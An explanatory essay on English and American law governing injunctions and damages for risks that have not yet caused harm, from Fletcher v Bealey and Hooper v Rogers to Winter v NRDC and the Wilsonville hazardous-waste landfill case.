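# Can a court award damages or grant an injunction for a risk that has not yet materialised? Precedents for legal action before harm

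## What courts usually require before they act

Courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened. A pre-harm action is a lawsuit or prosecution based on a danger that has not yet caused the feared injury. Whether one can succeed depends a great deal on what the person bringing it asks for. English and American courts have long granted injunctions (orders to do something or stop doing it) against future harm, though these are hard to get. Courts rarely award damages (money a wrongdoer must pay to the person wronged) when the claimant can show only a risk. In criminal law, legislatures have made some kinds of endangerment an offence in themselves, so a prosecutor can win a conviction without any injury. Some civil statutes likewise let a public body get an order before the danger causes harm.

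### Why negligence needs an injury

Tort law is the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. The most common tort claim is negligence, which requires the claimant to prove four things. First, the defendant owed her a duty to take care, as drivers do to other people on the road. Second, the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. Third, the breach caused something to happen to her. Fourth, what happened amounts to damage, which roughly means that it left her worse off. If any of these is missing, the claim fails. A driver who runs a red light at ninety miles an hour but hits nobody is not liable in negligence, because the driving caused no damage.

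Negligence law exists to make good a loss, so the claimant must prove one. The UK Supreme Court's *Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey Plc* (2018) quotes Lord Hoffmann's statement that a negligence claim "is incomplete without proof of damage". Trespass requires no such proof. Someone who walks across a neighbour's field without permission commits a trespass even if he damages nothing, and the neighbour can sue, though she may get only a token sum. The claim protects her right to decide who comes onto her land, which the walker violates as soon as he crosses the boundary.

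He wrote that in *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), where the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whether a serious risk could count as an injury. The claimants had breathed asbestos dust at work through their employers' negligence and had developed pleural plaques, small scars on the membrane around the lungs. Plaques almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into anything worse. They do indicate heavy exposure, and according to statistics before the court, workers like these had a 5% chance of a life-threatening asbestos disease. For about twenty years insurers had settled such claims on the assumption that the plaques, the risk and the worry together amounted to an injury. The Lords unanimously disagreed. Lord Scott reasoned that none of the three was an injury on its own, so they could not become one in combination.

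Fordham (2008), in *Risk and Anxiety*, defends the result partly by arguing that any payment for a risk will be the wrong amount. If a disease would cost its victim £200,000, a worker with a 5% chance of getting it would receive £10,000. Of every twenty such workers, nineteen would be paid for an illness they never got, and one would be paid £190,000 too little. This is a good objection if damages are meant to compensate each person accurately, but a weaker one if they are meant to make employers pay for the danger they create, since the employer would have paid about the right total across the whole group. Fordham also concedes that every personal injury award involves guessing at the claimant's future. Lord Nicholls, dissenting in an earlier case about a cancer patient whose misdiagnosis cut his chance of recovery from 42% to 25%, thought the line between damage and a lost chance of avoiding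 it was close to arbitrary.

Damage need not be visible or painful, however. The *Dryden* claimants made catalytic converters in factories that their employer had failed to clean properly, and exposure to platinum salts left them sensitised. They had no symptoms and would never have any if they kept away from the salts. But they could no longer do that kind of work, and two of them lost their jobs. They won in the UK Supreme Court because the change in their bodies had left them worse off in a way that plaques had not. A claimant who has a contract with the defendant, unlike a stranger who lives near the factory, can also avoid the rule, because a breach of contract is actionable without proof of loss. Stevens (2007), in *Johnston v NEI*, argued that the asbestos workers had "a perfectly good claim" against their employers on that basis.

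### Proof, and the one per cent chance

A civil claimant has to prove that the facts are more likely than not to be true. This standard is called the balance of probabilities, or in America a preponderance of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) describes it as the default in American civil litigation and explains that it divides the risk of a mistaken verdict about equally between the two sides. In the House of Lords decision *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann described proof as a "binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". A judge who thinks it 51% likely that a traffic light was red must therefore treat it as red, but not if the likelihood is 49%.

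Requiring proof that harm is more likely than not is reasonable for disputes such as whether a traffic light was red, but it handles rare disasters poorly. Imagine a plant with a 1% chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people. Its expected death toll is 100, the same as that of a plant certain to kill 100. If the neighbours have to prove that deaths are more likely than not, they win against the second plant and lose against the first. Better science would not change this, because even if they established the 1% figure beyond dispute, it would still be far below the 50% threshold.

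Courts can avoid this problem by treating the risk itself as the fact to be proved. The neighbours show that the plant more likely than not carries a 1% chance of disaster, and the court then decides whether 1% is enough. English judges have worked this out most carefully in child protection, where the Children Act 1989 allows a court to put a child into care if the child "is likely to suffer" significant harm. In *In re H* (1996) the House of Lords decided that "likely" here means a real possibility that nobody could sensibly ignore given the nature and gravity of the harm, not a probability above 50%. *Evidence allowed*, a summary of that case, describes this as a comparatively low level of risk. The underlying facts must still be proved to the ordinary standard of more likely than not. Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) quotes Baroness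 Hale's insistence in the 2008 case that the seriousness of the consequences does not change that standard.

There are therefore two stages, and a case can fail at the first. The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013) recounts an earlier case in which someone had bruised a four-week-old baby and the trial judge could not tell which parent had done it. She reasoned that there was a real possibility that it was the mother, and therefore a real possibility that the mother would hurt her next child. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because a prediction has to rest on proved facts, and a suspicion about the past is not enough. Lord Browne-Wilkinson had dissented from that rule in *In re H*, on the ground that people normally assess risks from a collection of signs, none of them conclusive. I think his point is fair for any danger without a track record, where there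 are few past events to prove. But the majority were worried about the state taking children from their parents on mere suspicion, and they were interpreting one section of one statute, so a court is not obliged to apply their two stages, or their generous reading of "likely", to a dispute about a factory.

### Injunctions, damages and prosecutions

The person wronged can claim damages, but in negligence must usually wait until the loss has occurred. Someone whose rights are only threatened can seek an injunction. Public officials can seek one too, for instance to stop a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. Statutes give the same power to particular bodies, as the Children Act does to local authorities. In American federal courts, a private claimant also needs standing, a personal stake in the dispute. The state brings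 most prosecutions, although English law lets private citizens start some. The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the civil one. For an endangerment offence, she must prove that the defendant created the danger, not that it would have led to disaster. She must often also prove recklessness, meaning that the defendant consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

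Injunctions come in two main kinds. A permanent injunction comes at the end of the case, once the claimant has won. The test in American federal courts comes from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose full opinion WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes. The claimant must show four things:

1. an irreparable injury, one that money paid later could not make good;
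2. that damages and other ordinary legal remedies are inadequate;
3. that the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an order;
4. that an order would not harm the public interest.

The Supreme Court rejected a rule that would have granted injunctions almost automatically to patent holders who had won at trial. A claimant can therefore prove her whole case and still receive only money. The Court's wording also requires that she "has suffered" an irreparable injury, which suited a patent that eBay had already infringed but is hard to apply to an injury that has not yet happened. English law calls an injunction against a feared future wrong *quia timet* ("because he fears") and has a specific test for how near the harm must be.

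A preliminary injunction lasts only until the court decides the case, but it is often the most important order because a trial may be years away. The leading U.S. authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California because, they said, the sonar injured whales and dolphins. The lower courts held that a claimant with a strong case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court found that standard too lenient and held that the claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely. The claimant must also show that it will probably win at trial, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the injunction is in the public interest.

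The change from "possible" to "likely" makes an enormous difference for improbable disasters, because a 1% chance is a possibility but hardly anyone would call it likely. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, preferred a sliding scale, under which a claimant who is very likely to win at trial could get an injunction on a lower likelihood of harm. The majority left a small opening for cases about new activities. They thought it relevant that the Navy had been training in those waters for forty years and that this was not a new activity with completely unknown effects, but they did not explain how they would treat one that was.

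### The Hand formula

Judges have a method for taking small probabilities of harm seriously when they decide whether a defendant breached a duty of care. It comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew was moving barges in New York Harbor when the barge *Anna C* and five others broke adrift. The *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller holed it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had left twenty-one hours before the barges broke loose and had no excuse for his absence. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended.

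Judge Learned Hand answered by comparing three quantities: the probability of the accident ($P$), the size of the loss if it happens ($L$), and the burden of adequate precautions ($B$). Leaving out the precaution is careless when

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a chemical tank has a 1% chance of leaking this year, and a leak would do \$5 million of damage to the houses below it. The expected loss is 0.01 × \$5 million, or \$50,000. If a \$20,000 valve would rule out the leak for the year, the owner ought to fit it, even though a leak is unlikely. If the valve costs \$80,000, he can leave it off without being careless.

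But the people in the houses cannot sue in negligence over the missing valve, because until the tank leaks they have no damage. Hand's formula defines carelessness, which is only one element of the claim. The *Anna C* had already sunk when Hand applied the formula, and even then her owner could recover only two thirds of the sinking damages, one third from each of the two companies involved with the tug.

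*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for the acts of AI agents, notes that the formula's use as a definition of negligence is debated, and that under the English *Bolam* case a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion accepts what she did. The formula is also hard to apply because usually nobody knows $P$ or $L$. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an AI system's internal risk assessments could supply both numbers, and that claimants could obtain them as evidence.

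Before an accident, the formula works only as a threat. An owner who faces a 1% chance of paying \$5 million for a leak has good reason to buy a \$20,000 valve, because his expected loss is \$50,000. If he is worth only \$1 million, he can't lose more than that, so his expected loss is \$10,000 and the valve costs more than it saves him. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the general point, in discussing frontier AI, that injurers with less at stake than tort law assumes take too little care. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) adds that tort litigation takes years, citing as an example the pending lawsuits that connect AI chatbots to psychosis and suicide. I think these are the best reasons for allowing pre-harm actions. If a loss is larger than everything the defendant owns, damages afterwards won't fully compensate the victims, and the prospect of paying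 them won't deter the defendant enough.

### Likelihood, gravity, nearness and cost

Courts decide most pre-harm cases by asking how likely the harm is, how grave it would be, how soon it would come, and who would bear the burden of the order. Judges seldom put a number on likelihood. They use terms such as "likely" and "real possibility", which can mean very different probabilities. If the harm would be grave enough, a low probability can sometimes suffice. Baroness Hale, then a judge of the Court of Appeal, wrote in *Re C and B*, a 2001 child protection case, that "a comparatively small risk of really serious harm" can justify action. She added that slight harm might not, even if it is almost certain.

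How soon a harm will happen is a separate question from how likely it is. A dam that is certain to fail in eighty years poses a likely but remote danger, and a judge can reasonably tell the people downstream to come back later, when the evidence will be better. In *Winter*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a treatise under which courts do not issue preliminary injunctions merely to prevent "the possibility of some remote future injury". But waiting is a bad idea if the harm will arrive too suddenly for anyone to get back to court.

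In the Navy sonar case, the Court was willing to assume that the sonar would irreparably harm whales, but it refused the restrictions because of the burden on the Navy. One restriction would have required the Navy to switch off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, instead of the 200 yards in the Navy's own rule. That would have made the shutdown area more than a hundred times larger, and officers testified that each extra shutdown could waste several days of training. Courts also commonly require a claimant who gets a preliminary injunction to promise to cover the defendant's losses, or put up security for them, in case the order turns out to have been a mistake. For someone trying to stop a billion-dollar project, that condition may be harder to meet than any of the others.

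## Fletcher v Bealey: how near a feared harm must be

In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a papermaker sought a *quia timet* injunction to stop the dumping of vat waste from alkali works, factories that made soda and similar chemicals, on land upstream of his mill. The mill took its water from the river, and he feared that liquid would seep out of the waste heap and spoil the water, though none had yet harmed him. Mr Justice Pearson refused the injunction, and English courts still quote the test he used.

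The claimant must prove that the danger is imminent and that the damage, if it comes, will be very substantial. Pearson added that he would "almost" require the damage to be irreparable. Under his explanation, a claimant can show that the danger is so close that nobody can doubt that delay would let the damage happen. Otherwise, the claimant must show that he will be unable to protect himself from the damage whenever it comes. A barrister in a later case gave the example of a man living beside a factory chimney that he thinks is about to collapse. The chimney would come down in seconds, so he can't wait until it starts falling to go to court.

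The papermaker could wait to sue, because the people responsible for the heap could keep the liquid out of the river with due care, and someone might find a way to make the waste harmless before any of it began to flow. Pearson dismissed the claim and ordered the papermaker to pay costs, but expressly allowed him to sue again if he suffered actual injury or the danger became imminent. A summary of the decision appears in Uniper's *Claimant's Authorities Bundle for Hearing on 30 July 2025* (2025), a collection of law reports that the energy company gave the High Court when it wanted to keep trespassers off a power station.

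Pearson thought that courts could sometimes act before damage occurred. He relied on Lord Justice Mellish, who had said in 1874 that if a claimant was certainly about to suffer very substantial damage, the court would stop the defendant at once. But Mellish had found from experience that, with some nuisances, nobody could be certain of serious damage until some of it had occurred.

### From "imminent" to "not premature"

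The next important case, *Morris v Redland Bricks Ltd* (House of Lords, 1969), added the cost of prevention as a consideration. A brick company's excavations threatened to remove the support from its neighbours' land, and the lower courts had ordered the company to restore it. This was a mandatory injunction, which requires the defendant to do something, whereas a prohibitory injunction forbids him from doing something. Lord Upjohn held that to get a mandatory injunction against a future harm, a claimant must show "a very strong probability upon the facts" of grave danger, and that saying *timeo* ("I am afraid") is not enough.

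According to ICLR's *Redland Bricks Ltd. Appellants and Morris and Another Respondents* (1969), the restoration works would have cost an estimated £35,000, the land was worth £1,600, and the Lords reversed the Court of Appeal. In terms of the Hand formula, the burden was almost twenty-two times the loss, even if the neighbours were certain to lose all their land. The potential loss would have been far greater if the ground had been holding up a school, so the case is weak authority for refusing an order when lives are at stake.

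The order also failed to specify the works the company had to carry out to restore support. Lord Upjohn insisted that a defendant must know exactly what he has to do, so that he can instruct his contractors properly. This second defect is a bigger problem for anyone worried about an unfamiliar danger. A claimant who can prove that something is dangerous, but doesn't know how to make it safe, will struggle to draft a mandatory order. She may do better to ask for a prohibitory one, because an order to stop doing something is easy to understand.

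The Court of Appeal then loosened the meaning of "imminent" in *Hooper v Rogers* (1974). Albert Hooper and Digory Rogers owned adjoining farmhouses in Cornwall and shared the steep land around them. In December 1971 Rogers, without warning, had a bulldozer deepen a track across the slope below Hooper's house, about 80 feet from the house at its nearest point. A surveyor predicted that soil would fall away from the cut edge, the trees above would topple, and the erosion would spread uphill until the farmhouse lost its footings and collapsed. When he returned in 1973, the erosion had started, but he could not say when it would reach the house.

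Rogers argued that the harm was therefore neither certain nor imminent. He relied on Pearson's test and on an 1834 case about a steam engine that might have damaged the banks of the River Witham by pumping too much water into it. Lord Justice Russell answered that in both cases "imminent" meant only that the claimant must not come to court prematurely. Hooper had not done so, because Rogers had already dug the track, the trial judge had found a "real probability" of damage to the house, and no one had given evidence that any later measure would save it. The track therefore needed to be filled in without delay, even if the collapse was decades off.

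Russell also declined to fix a minimum likelihood. He said the degree of probability "is not an absolute standard", and the court should aim at justice between the parties in all the circumstances. This test is more generous to claimants than Lord Upjohn's "very strong probability", and it makes results harder to predict. The decision also rests on limited evidence, since Rogers called no witness to say that a retaining wall higher up the slope could prevent the damage later. If he had, Hooper might have been in the same position as the papermaker.

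Not all later judges followed Russell's relaxed approach. In *Islington v Elliott* (2012), tree roots from council land were spreading towards the neighbours' buildings. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the council did nothing for three years and said it would not remove the trees without proof that the roots were causing significant damage. The neighbours sued, and the council removed the trees before trial, leaving only the neighbours' legal costs in dispute. The county court thought the neighbours would probably have won an injunction and awarded them a large part of their costs, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Patten wrote that an injunction interferes with the defendant's property and may force him to spend money, so the risk of damage must be "both imminent and real".

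That seems hard on the neighbours, who said that the council would never have acted without the threat of an order. The Court of Appeal answered that the council had eventually decided to remove the trees and had done so in time. If an early lawsuit persuades the defendant to deal with the danger, the court may therefore conclude that the lawsuit was unnecessary.

In a patent case the following year, Mr Justice Birss took a position between these two. The drug company Teva had obtained approval to sell a generic version of an HIV medicine while Bristol-Myers Squibb's patent was still in force, and would not say when it planned to launch. Birss granted an injunction. He asked whether there was a "sufficiently strong" probability that the patent holder would need one, and said the required probability varies from case to case, although "mere possibilities are never enough". He was willing to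 judge Teva by its preparations as well as its stated intentions.

### Vastint's two stages

Mr Justice Marcus Smith tried to put these cases in order in *Vastint Leeds Bv v Persons Unknown* (2018). A property company was about to redevelop the old Tetley brewery site in Leeds, where some of the buildings were unstable and contained asbestos. It had put up fences and hired patrols, and it wanted an injunction against whoever might break in next. The judge asked two questions:

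1. Is there a strong probability that the defendant will breach the claimant's rights unless the court stops him?
2. If he did, would the harm be so grave and irreparable that damages would be inadequate, even with an immediate injunction against any further breach?

The company feared people living in caravans, people holding illegal raves, and fly-tippers. People had got onto the estate four times since 2011, mostly with caravans, so the judge found a strong probability that it would happen again. No raves had been held there, but some had been held at a sister company's site in East London. The Leeds site also had a tempting empty warehouse, and unknown people had been setting off the alarms. "With some hesitation", the judge found a strong probability of raves too. He refused an order against fly-tippers because the evidence showed little more than that fly-tipping happens at other development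 sites.

On the second question, someone might be badly hurt in the buildings, and money is a poor remedy for that. The company could in theory sue trespassers for the cost of removing them, but it would probably never collect. The judge thought a court should look at "the reality of the situation", so he treated this loss as one that damages would not repair. The same reasoning ought to apply to a company that could cause an accident costing more than it owns.

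Marcus Smith adopted Russell's reading of imminence, under which the remedy must not be premature. He granted the order even though he wrote that it was "impossible to say when" the next caravans would come. Mrs Justice Falk, in *RGCM Ltd v Lockwood & Ors* (2019), went further and explained "imminent danger" as a strong probability that the defendant would breach the claimant's rights, a definition with no element of time. The older meaning survives, however. Grant's *Procedural aspects* (2020), a barrister's guide to these orders, notes that for temporary injunctions the Court of Appeal asks for a "sufficiently real and imminent risk" of a wrong.

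The first question in the two-stage test is about the breach, not the injury that might follow from it. Trespass is complete once someone crosses the boundary, so the property company had to show that people would probably get in, but not that a falling wall would probably crush anyone. If a neighbour fears an explosion and her claim is in negligence, or in nuisance for physical damage to her house, the defendant does not breach her rights until the damage occurs. She therefore has to show a strong probability of the explosion itself. This gives her a much weaker chance of an injunction than the company, even if the injuries they fear are equally unlikely.

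The Supreme Court allowed prevention to go further in *Wolverhampton v London Gypsies and Travellers* (2023). Some 38 councils or groups of councils had obtained injunctions against unauthorised camps, addressed to "persons unknown". These orders bound people who had never threatened to camp anywhere and against whom the council had no claim when the judge made the order. The court held that judges have the power to make such orders. Injunctions belong to equity, the branch of English law that developed to provide remedies where the ordinary ones were inadequate, and judges may adapt them to new problems.

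The Court attached strict conditions, according to the law report in Uniper's bundle. The applicant must show a compelling need that no other remedy adequately meets, and must tell the judge whatever the absent people might have said in their own defence. The order must go no further than necessary, be tightly limited in time and place, and let anyone it affects ask the court to change or cancel it. The justices also warned against treating their remarks as a code for other kinds of case, such as protests. The decision shows that a court can grant an injunction even when no wrongdoer has been identified. It does not lower the probability of harm that a claimant must prove, because many of these councils were dealing with something that had already happened repeatedly.

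### Money in place of an injunction

Hooper received £750 instead of an order that the track be filled in. His house was undamaged, so this is one of the few English precedents for awarding damages for harm that has not happened.

Ordinary damages were unavailable. Russell explained that a nuisance claim of this kind requires physical damage to the land or building, and that an owner can't recover for a fall in the property's market value even when future damage is certain. But the Chancery Amendment Act 1858, usually called Lord Cairns' Act, let a court that could grant an injunction award damages instead. In *Leeds Industrial Co-operative Society v Slack* (1924), a dispute about a new building that would block a neighbour's light once finished, the House of Lords decided by a majority that this power covers wrongs that are only threatened. The power is now in section 50 of the Senior Courts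 Act 1981, formerly called the Supreme Court Act.

The Court of Appeal had to decide whether the trial judge could have ordered Rogers to restore the slope, even if he would not have chosen to. Russell remarked that such an order might have been unwise, given the "unremitting hostility" between Hooper and Rogers. Because the judge had the power to make the order, he could award damages instead. Lord Upjohn had said in the Redland case, for reasons that are not entirely clear, that Lord Cairns' Act had nothing to do with the dispute before him, but the Court of Appeal still upheld Hooper's award.

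The trial judge based the sum on the cost of prevention, not on the value of the farmhouse multiplied by the chance that it would fall down. He worked out what it would cost to put back and pack down the volume of soil that Rogers had removed. The cost was considerably more than £750, but Hooper's claim was limited to £750, so he received that amount. The judge also found about £40 of actual damage to Hooper's use of the shared land, which Rogers did not dispute on appeal.

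This avoids Fordham's objection that any payment for a risk will be the wrong amount. Filling in the track costs the same whether or not the house would otherwise have fallen, so the payment is the right amount either way, provided that Hooper spends it on the work. He could do the work because he co-owned the land. If the danger is a badly maintained tank inside someone else's factory, the neighbours can't repair it, and paying them the cost of repairs would not make them safer.

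Courts have also used a different measure of damages. In *Jaggard v Sawyer and another*, reported in Estates Gazette, a couple built a house that they could reach only by driving over a private avenue. The judge refused to stop them and instead awarded the residents what the couple should have been prepared to pay for permission. He set this at £6,250, or £694.44 for each resident, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award. This measure works well enough for a right of way, but it would be much harder to say what a plant should pay its neighbours for permission to expose them to a small chance of death.

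However a court measures damages in place of an injunction, it can award them only if it could have granted the injunction. The Estates Gazette reports a claim against a developer who had broken a covenant but had sold every house on the site before the claimants sued. No court could then have ordered him to rebuild the estate, so the judge had no power to award damages instead. The asbestos workers in *Rothwell* would presumably have met the same obstacle, since no injunction could have removed the dust from their lungs. Lord Cairns' Act therefore helps only someone whose feared harm is still avoidable, and serious and likely enough to justify an injunction. It does not create a general right to payment for being put at risk.

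### The American rules

American courts apply different tests of timing at different stages of a case. Under *Winter v. NRDC*, the Navy sonar case, a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. A claimant in federal court who wanted a reactor shut down during the lawsuit would have to meet this test. A temporary injunction is also at issue in the 2026 Florida litigation over frontier AI development.

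The fullest discussion of imminence for permanent injunctions is in *In re COVID-Related Restrictions on Religious Services* (Laster, 2022), a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery. Two religious leaders sued over the state governor's limits on worship early in the pandemic, which at one point allowed no more than ten people at a service. The governor had lifted the restrictions more than two years before the ruling. The claimants wanted a permanent injunction against similar restrictions, and the governor replied that they faced no imminent irreparable harm.

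Vice Chancellor Laster held that they did not need to. A claimant seeking a preliminary injunction asks the court to act before it has heard the whole case, and so must show why the order can't wait. The harm must be irreparable, because otherwise the final judgment could put it right, and imminent, because otherwise the court could give final judgment before the harm occurred. Once the court has heard the whole case, there is no later judgment to wait for. The claimant must then win on the merits and show that other remedies are inadequate and that the balance of fairness favours an order.

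Laster thought Delaware had adopted the imminence requirement by mistake. He traced it to a 1985 decision about two television stations with similar call letters. That decision copied the test for preliminary injunctions into the test for permanent ones and cited a case that did not support doing so. He also collected criticism of the U.S. Supreme Court's *eBay* test. Many scholars regard its first two requirements, irreparable injury and inadequate damages, as the same. Laster treated irreparable harm as only one way to show that damages are inadequate. Another is to show that the defendant is insolvent and could not pay, which is close to what the English judge said about trespassers in Leeds.

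The claimants lost anyway. They had to show a "reasonable apprehension" of a future wrong, based on objectively good reasons and not just their own fears. The governor had not reimposed the limits during two years of new variants, had exempted churches from a mask rule in January 2022, and had promised another pastor in a settlement not to single out places of worship. Laster called the prospect of another surge as bad as the one in early 2020 "speculative at best". If the governor did act, the claimants could return to court.

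This is very similar to what Pearson told the papermaker, and it shows a gap in Laster's argument, because a court can still act after a case ends if the claimant can sue again. A judge who no longer asks whether the harm is imminent can still ask whether a later lawsuit would be soon enough, and will often reach the same result. The ruling also has limited authority. It comes from a state trial court and departs from a formula that Delaware's Supreme Court has repeated, and federal judges remain bound by *eBay*.

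English and Delaware judges also differ about which stage calls for more caution. In the Islington case, Patten thought that a court should be especially careful with a permanent injunction, because by then the claimant must prove that the infringement will happen. Laster thought that a claimant at the end of the case no longer has to show that the harm is imminent. The two views are compatible, since Patten was mainly concerned with how sure the court must be and Laster with how soon the harm must come. But a claimant with strong evidence of a distant harm would prefer Laster's approach.

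### A grave harm with no date

Suppose that a dam above a village has a 2% chance of failing in any given year. It will fail without warning and kill everyone below. The chance that it fails within $n$ years is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

That is about 10% over five years and 64% over fifty. Failure becomes more likely than not in the thirty-fifth year.

Whether the villagers can show a strong probability of harm therefore depends on how far ahead the judge looks, and none of the English cases specifies a period. The surveyor in Cornwall gave no date, and the Court of Appeal accepted damage "in the course of time", which suggests that a 64% chance of failure over fifty years might be enough. But Rogers's barrister cited a 1961 decision in which the Court of Appeal agreed that a danger three years away was not imminent enough, although that defendant had promised to take every precaution. In an American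 federal court, if the trial is two years away, the dam has about a 4% chance of failing before then, so the villagers have little hope of a preliminary injunction. They might win a permanent one at trial if the dam has not failed by then.

Pearson's second route seems to fit the villagers well, because a flood that comes without warning gives them no chance to protect themselves. Under it, they need not show when the dam will fail, but they may still have to show that it probably will. If the annual chance of failure were 0.02%, the total over fifty years would be about 1%, which is not a "strong probability" on any reading. Gee's *Commercial Injunctions*, a textbook that Marcus Smith quoted, helps the villagers somewhat. It states that courts are less willing to call an application premature when the consequences would be grave, provided there is "at least some real risk". But no judge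 in the English cases here granted an order against a catastrophe that was unlikely to happen.

There are good reasons to make claimants wait. Evidence and technology improve with time, and Pearson allowed for the possibility of a future treatment for the waste. The defendant may also fix the problem without a court order, as Islington's council did. An order made too early forces the defendant to spend money or give up a lawful activity to prevent something that might never happen. In the noise case *Lloyd v Symonds* (1998), Lord Justice Chadwick concluded that a court should not intervene if it could do complete justice once the nuisance had begun.

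Chadwick's condition is the important part, and noise satisfies it easily. The neighbours lose some sleep, go to court and get an order. The papermaker could also expect to notice pollution and return to court before it ruined him. But a court can't do complete justice to the villagers after the dam fails. Waiting won't give them a better case either, because nobody can see the danger getting closer. An engineer who inspects the dam the day before it fails will still put the chance of failure in the coming year at 2%. If a judge tells the villagers to return when the danger is imminent, they will never be able to show that it is.

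In *Graigola Merthyr Co Ltd v Swansea Corporation* (1928), a mine owner feared that a refilled reservoir would flood its workings. Lord Hanworth quoted the seventeenth-century judge Edward Coke's maxim that "preventing justice excelleth punishing justice". He was speaking of claimants who had enough evidence that injury would follow if the court did nothing, so a claimant relying on the maxim still needs that proof but need not wait for the injury.

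A judge who is unsure can also grant a narrower order. The conditions in the Wolverhampton case, a short time limit and a right to apply for changes, reduce the harm of acting too soon. The villagers could ask the court to make the owner keep the water below a stated level until engineers have strengthened the wall, rather than ask for the dam's demolition. The owner could then apply to have the limit lifted if a better inspection showed that the dam was sound.

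## Wilsonville and Reserve Mining: orders against pollution before proof of injury

American lawyers use the term anticipatory nuisance, or sometimes prospective nuisance, for a nuisance claim brought before the interference has begun. In a leading example, *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services, Inc.* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court made a waste company close a licensed landfill and dig up everything it had buried there. The law review article *A Dozen Landmark Nuisance Cases* (2020) includes the case. The majority required the harm to be highly probable, like the English judges who wanted a "strong probability". One judge would have accepted a much lower probability because the chemicals were so dangerous, and federal courts have read some pollution statutes in much the same way.

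### A landfill above a coal mine

In 1976 the Illinois Environmental Protection Agency licensed the company to bury hazardous waste on 130 acres in and beside the village of Wilsonville. The company dug seven trenches, each about 15 feet deep and up to 350 feet long, and filled them with steel drums and paper bags containing cyanide, arsenic, mercury, asbestos, pesticides and PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. Every delivery needed its own permit, and the company had obtained 185 of them by the first day of the trial. There was evidence that its representatives had told the village board they would bury no toxic materials at the site.

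The village sued in April 1977. The county, the local farm bureau and the state attorney general also sued, and the trial took 104 days. Much of it concerned the stability of the ground, because the site lay above a coal mine that had closed in 1954. The miners had removed about half the coal, 312 feet down, and left the rest as pillars to support the ground above. If the pillars fail, that ground sinks and cracks. A federal mining engineer testified that such sinking usually appears about forty years after a mine closes, which in Wilsonville would have meant the mid-1990s.

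Nolan Augenbaugh, who chaired a university department of mining engineering, showed that subsidence had started early. In June 1977 he found sunken ground and cracks in a wheat field about half a mile from the site. He returned the following March, had a trench dug across the cracks, and poured green dye into an opening in the ground ten feet away. The dye reached the trench within 25 minutes. He thought the ground under the landfill would crack too, letting water flow freely to the waste. He also described a "bathtub effect", in which water fills the landfill's trenches, overflows and contaminates the surrounding land.

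The company's experts agreed that the ground would sink, but said that it would not sink far, that the cracks would soon close, and that engineers could repair the damage. The company's own soil tests counted against it, however. After the site opened, the state agency suggested a limit on how easily liquid should pass through the soil under a hazardous-waste landfill. Samples taken by a geologist who testified for the company exceeded that limit by 10 to 700 times.

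The most alarming and most speculative evidence came from Arthur Zahalsky, a biochemist, who testified that the chemicals could mix as the drums decayed, and then burn or explode. He described a chain of reactions in one trench that began with degreasers and ended with burning PCBs, but he could not write out a precise formula for it or say when it would happen. A toxicologist for the company called such reactions impossible because the waste was in "absolute confinement". The trial judge gave this testimony little weight because the soil was more permeable than the company had thought. Many drums had also arrived leaking. The toxicologist had wrongly said that there was no groundwater under the site.

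The judge ordered the company to close the site, remove the waste and contaminated soil, and restore the land. The Illinois Appellate Court found the questions "very difficult" but upheld the order, and the state's highest court also upheld it. According to Illinois Issues (1981), a magazine on state affairs, the waste industry across the country had followed the case.

### What "highly probable" meant

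The Illinois Supreme Court took its test from a standard textbook on torts. A court may stop an activity if it is "highly probable" that the activity will lead to a nuisance. If the possibility is "merely uncertain or contingent", the court may leave the claimant to sue after the nuisance has occurred. The company argued that the law required a "dangerous probability", and the judges agreed that this was also correct. They did not explain whether the two phrases differ, because they thought the evidence was strong enough to meet either standard.

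It is not obvious how they reached that conclusion, given that the experts on explosions had called them only "entirely possible". The answer is that the judges did not require any particular accident to be highly probable. They considered whether the waste would escape in one way or another, whether through an explosion, seepage, sinking ground or the bathtub effect. The chance that at least one of several things will happen is higher than the chance of any one of them. If there were four independent routes, each with a 40% chance, the chance of an escape by at least one of them would be

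$$1 - 0.6^4 \approx 0.87$$

Sinking ground at Wilsonville would have made the other possible routes to harm more likely, so considering the routes together would raise the total probability of harm by less than if they were independent. A claimant who faces several possible accidents should still describe the feared harm broadly enough to include all of them.

Wilsonville is a limited precedent for acting before harm because residents were already complaining about the site. They reported dust, smells that burned their eyes and made them sick, and trucks spilling toxic liquid on the main street. On appeal, the company did not dispute that these problems interfered with people's use of their property. The judges said that dust and smells alone would not have justified closing the site, but they reasoned that a nuisance already existed and that "only the damage" lay in the future. Without the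 existing problems, the village would have had a harder case.

The company's permits did not protect it. The state agency had relied on company data that the trial showed to be wrong, including the company's view that any sinking would be negligible. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also took the company's side on the remedy. It warned that machinery could rupture the drums and cause fires or explosions, and suggested covering the site with a watertight cap and pumping out any contaminated liquid. The judges found it ironic that the EPA defended the site by citing some of the hazards the villagers feared. They also noted that the agency had no answer to the problem of the mine.

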